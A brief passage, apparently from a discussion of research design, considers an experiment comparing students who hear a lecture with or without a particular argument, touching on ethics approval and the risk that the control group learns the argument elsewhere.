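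An ethics committee would have little reason to object, since students at different universities already hear both kinds of lecture. The main practical difficulty is that students who heard the plain version might learn the argument during the year from the news, the textbook or a friend in another section, which would shrink the difference between the groups. But if most of them had learned it by the last survey, the researchers would also have found that leaving the argument out of a lecture does little to keep it from students.
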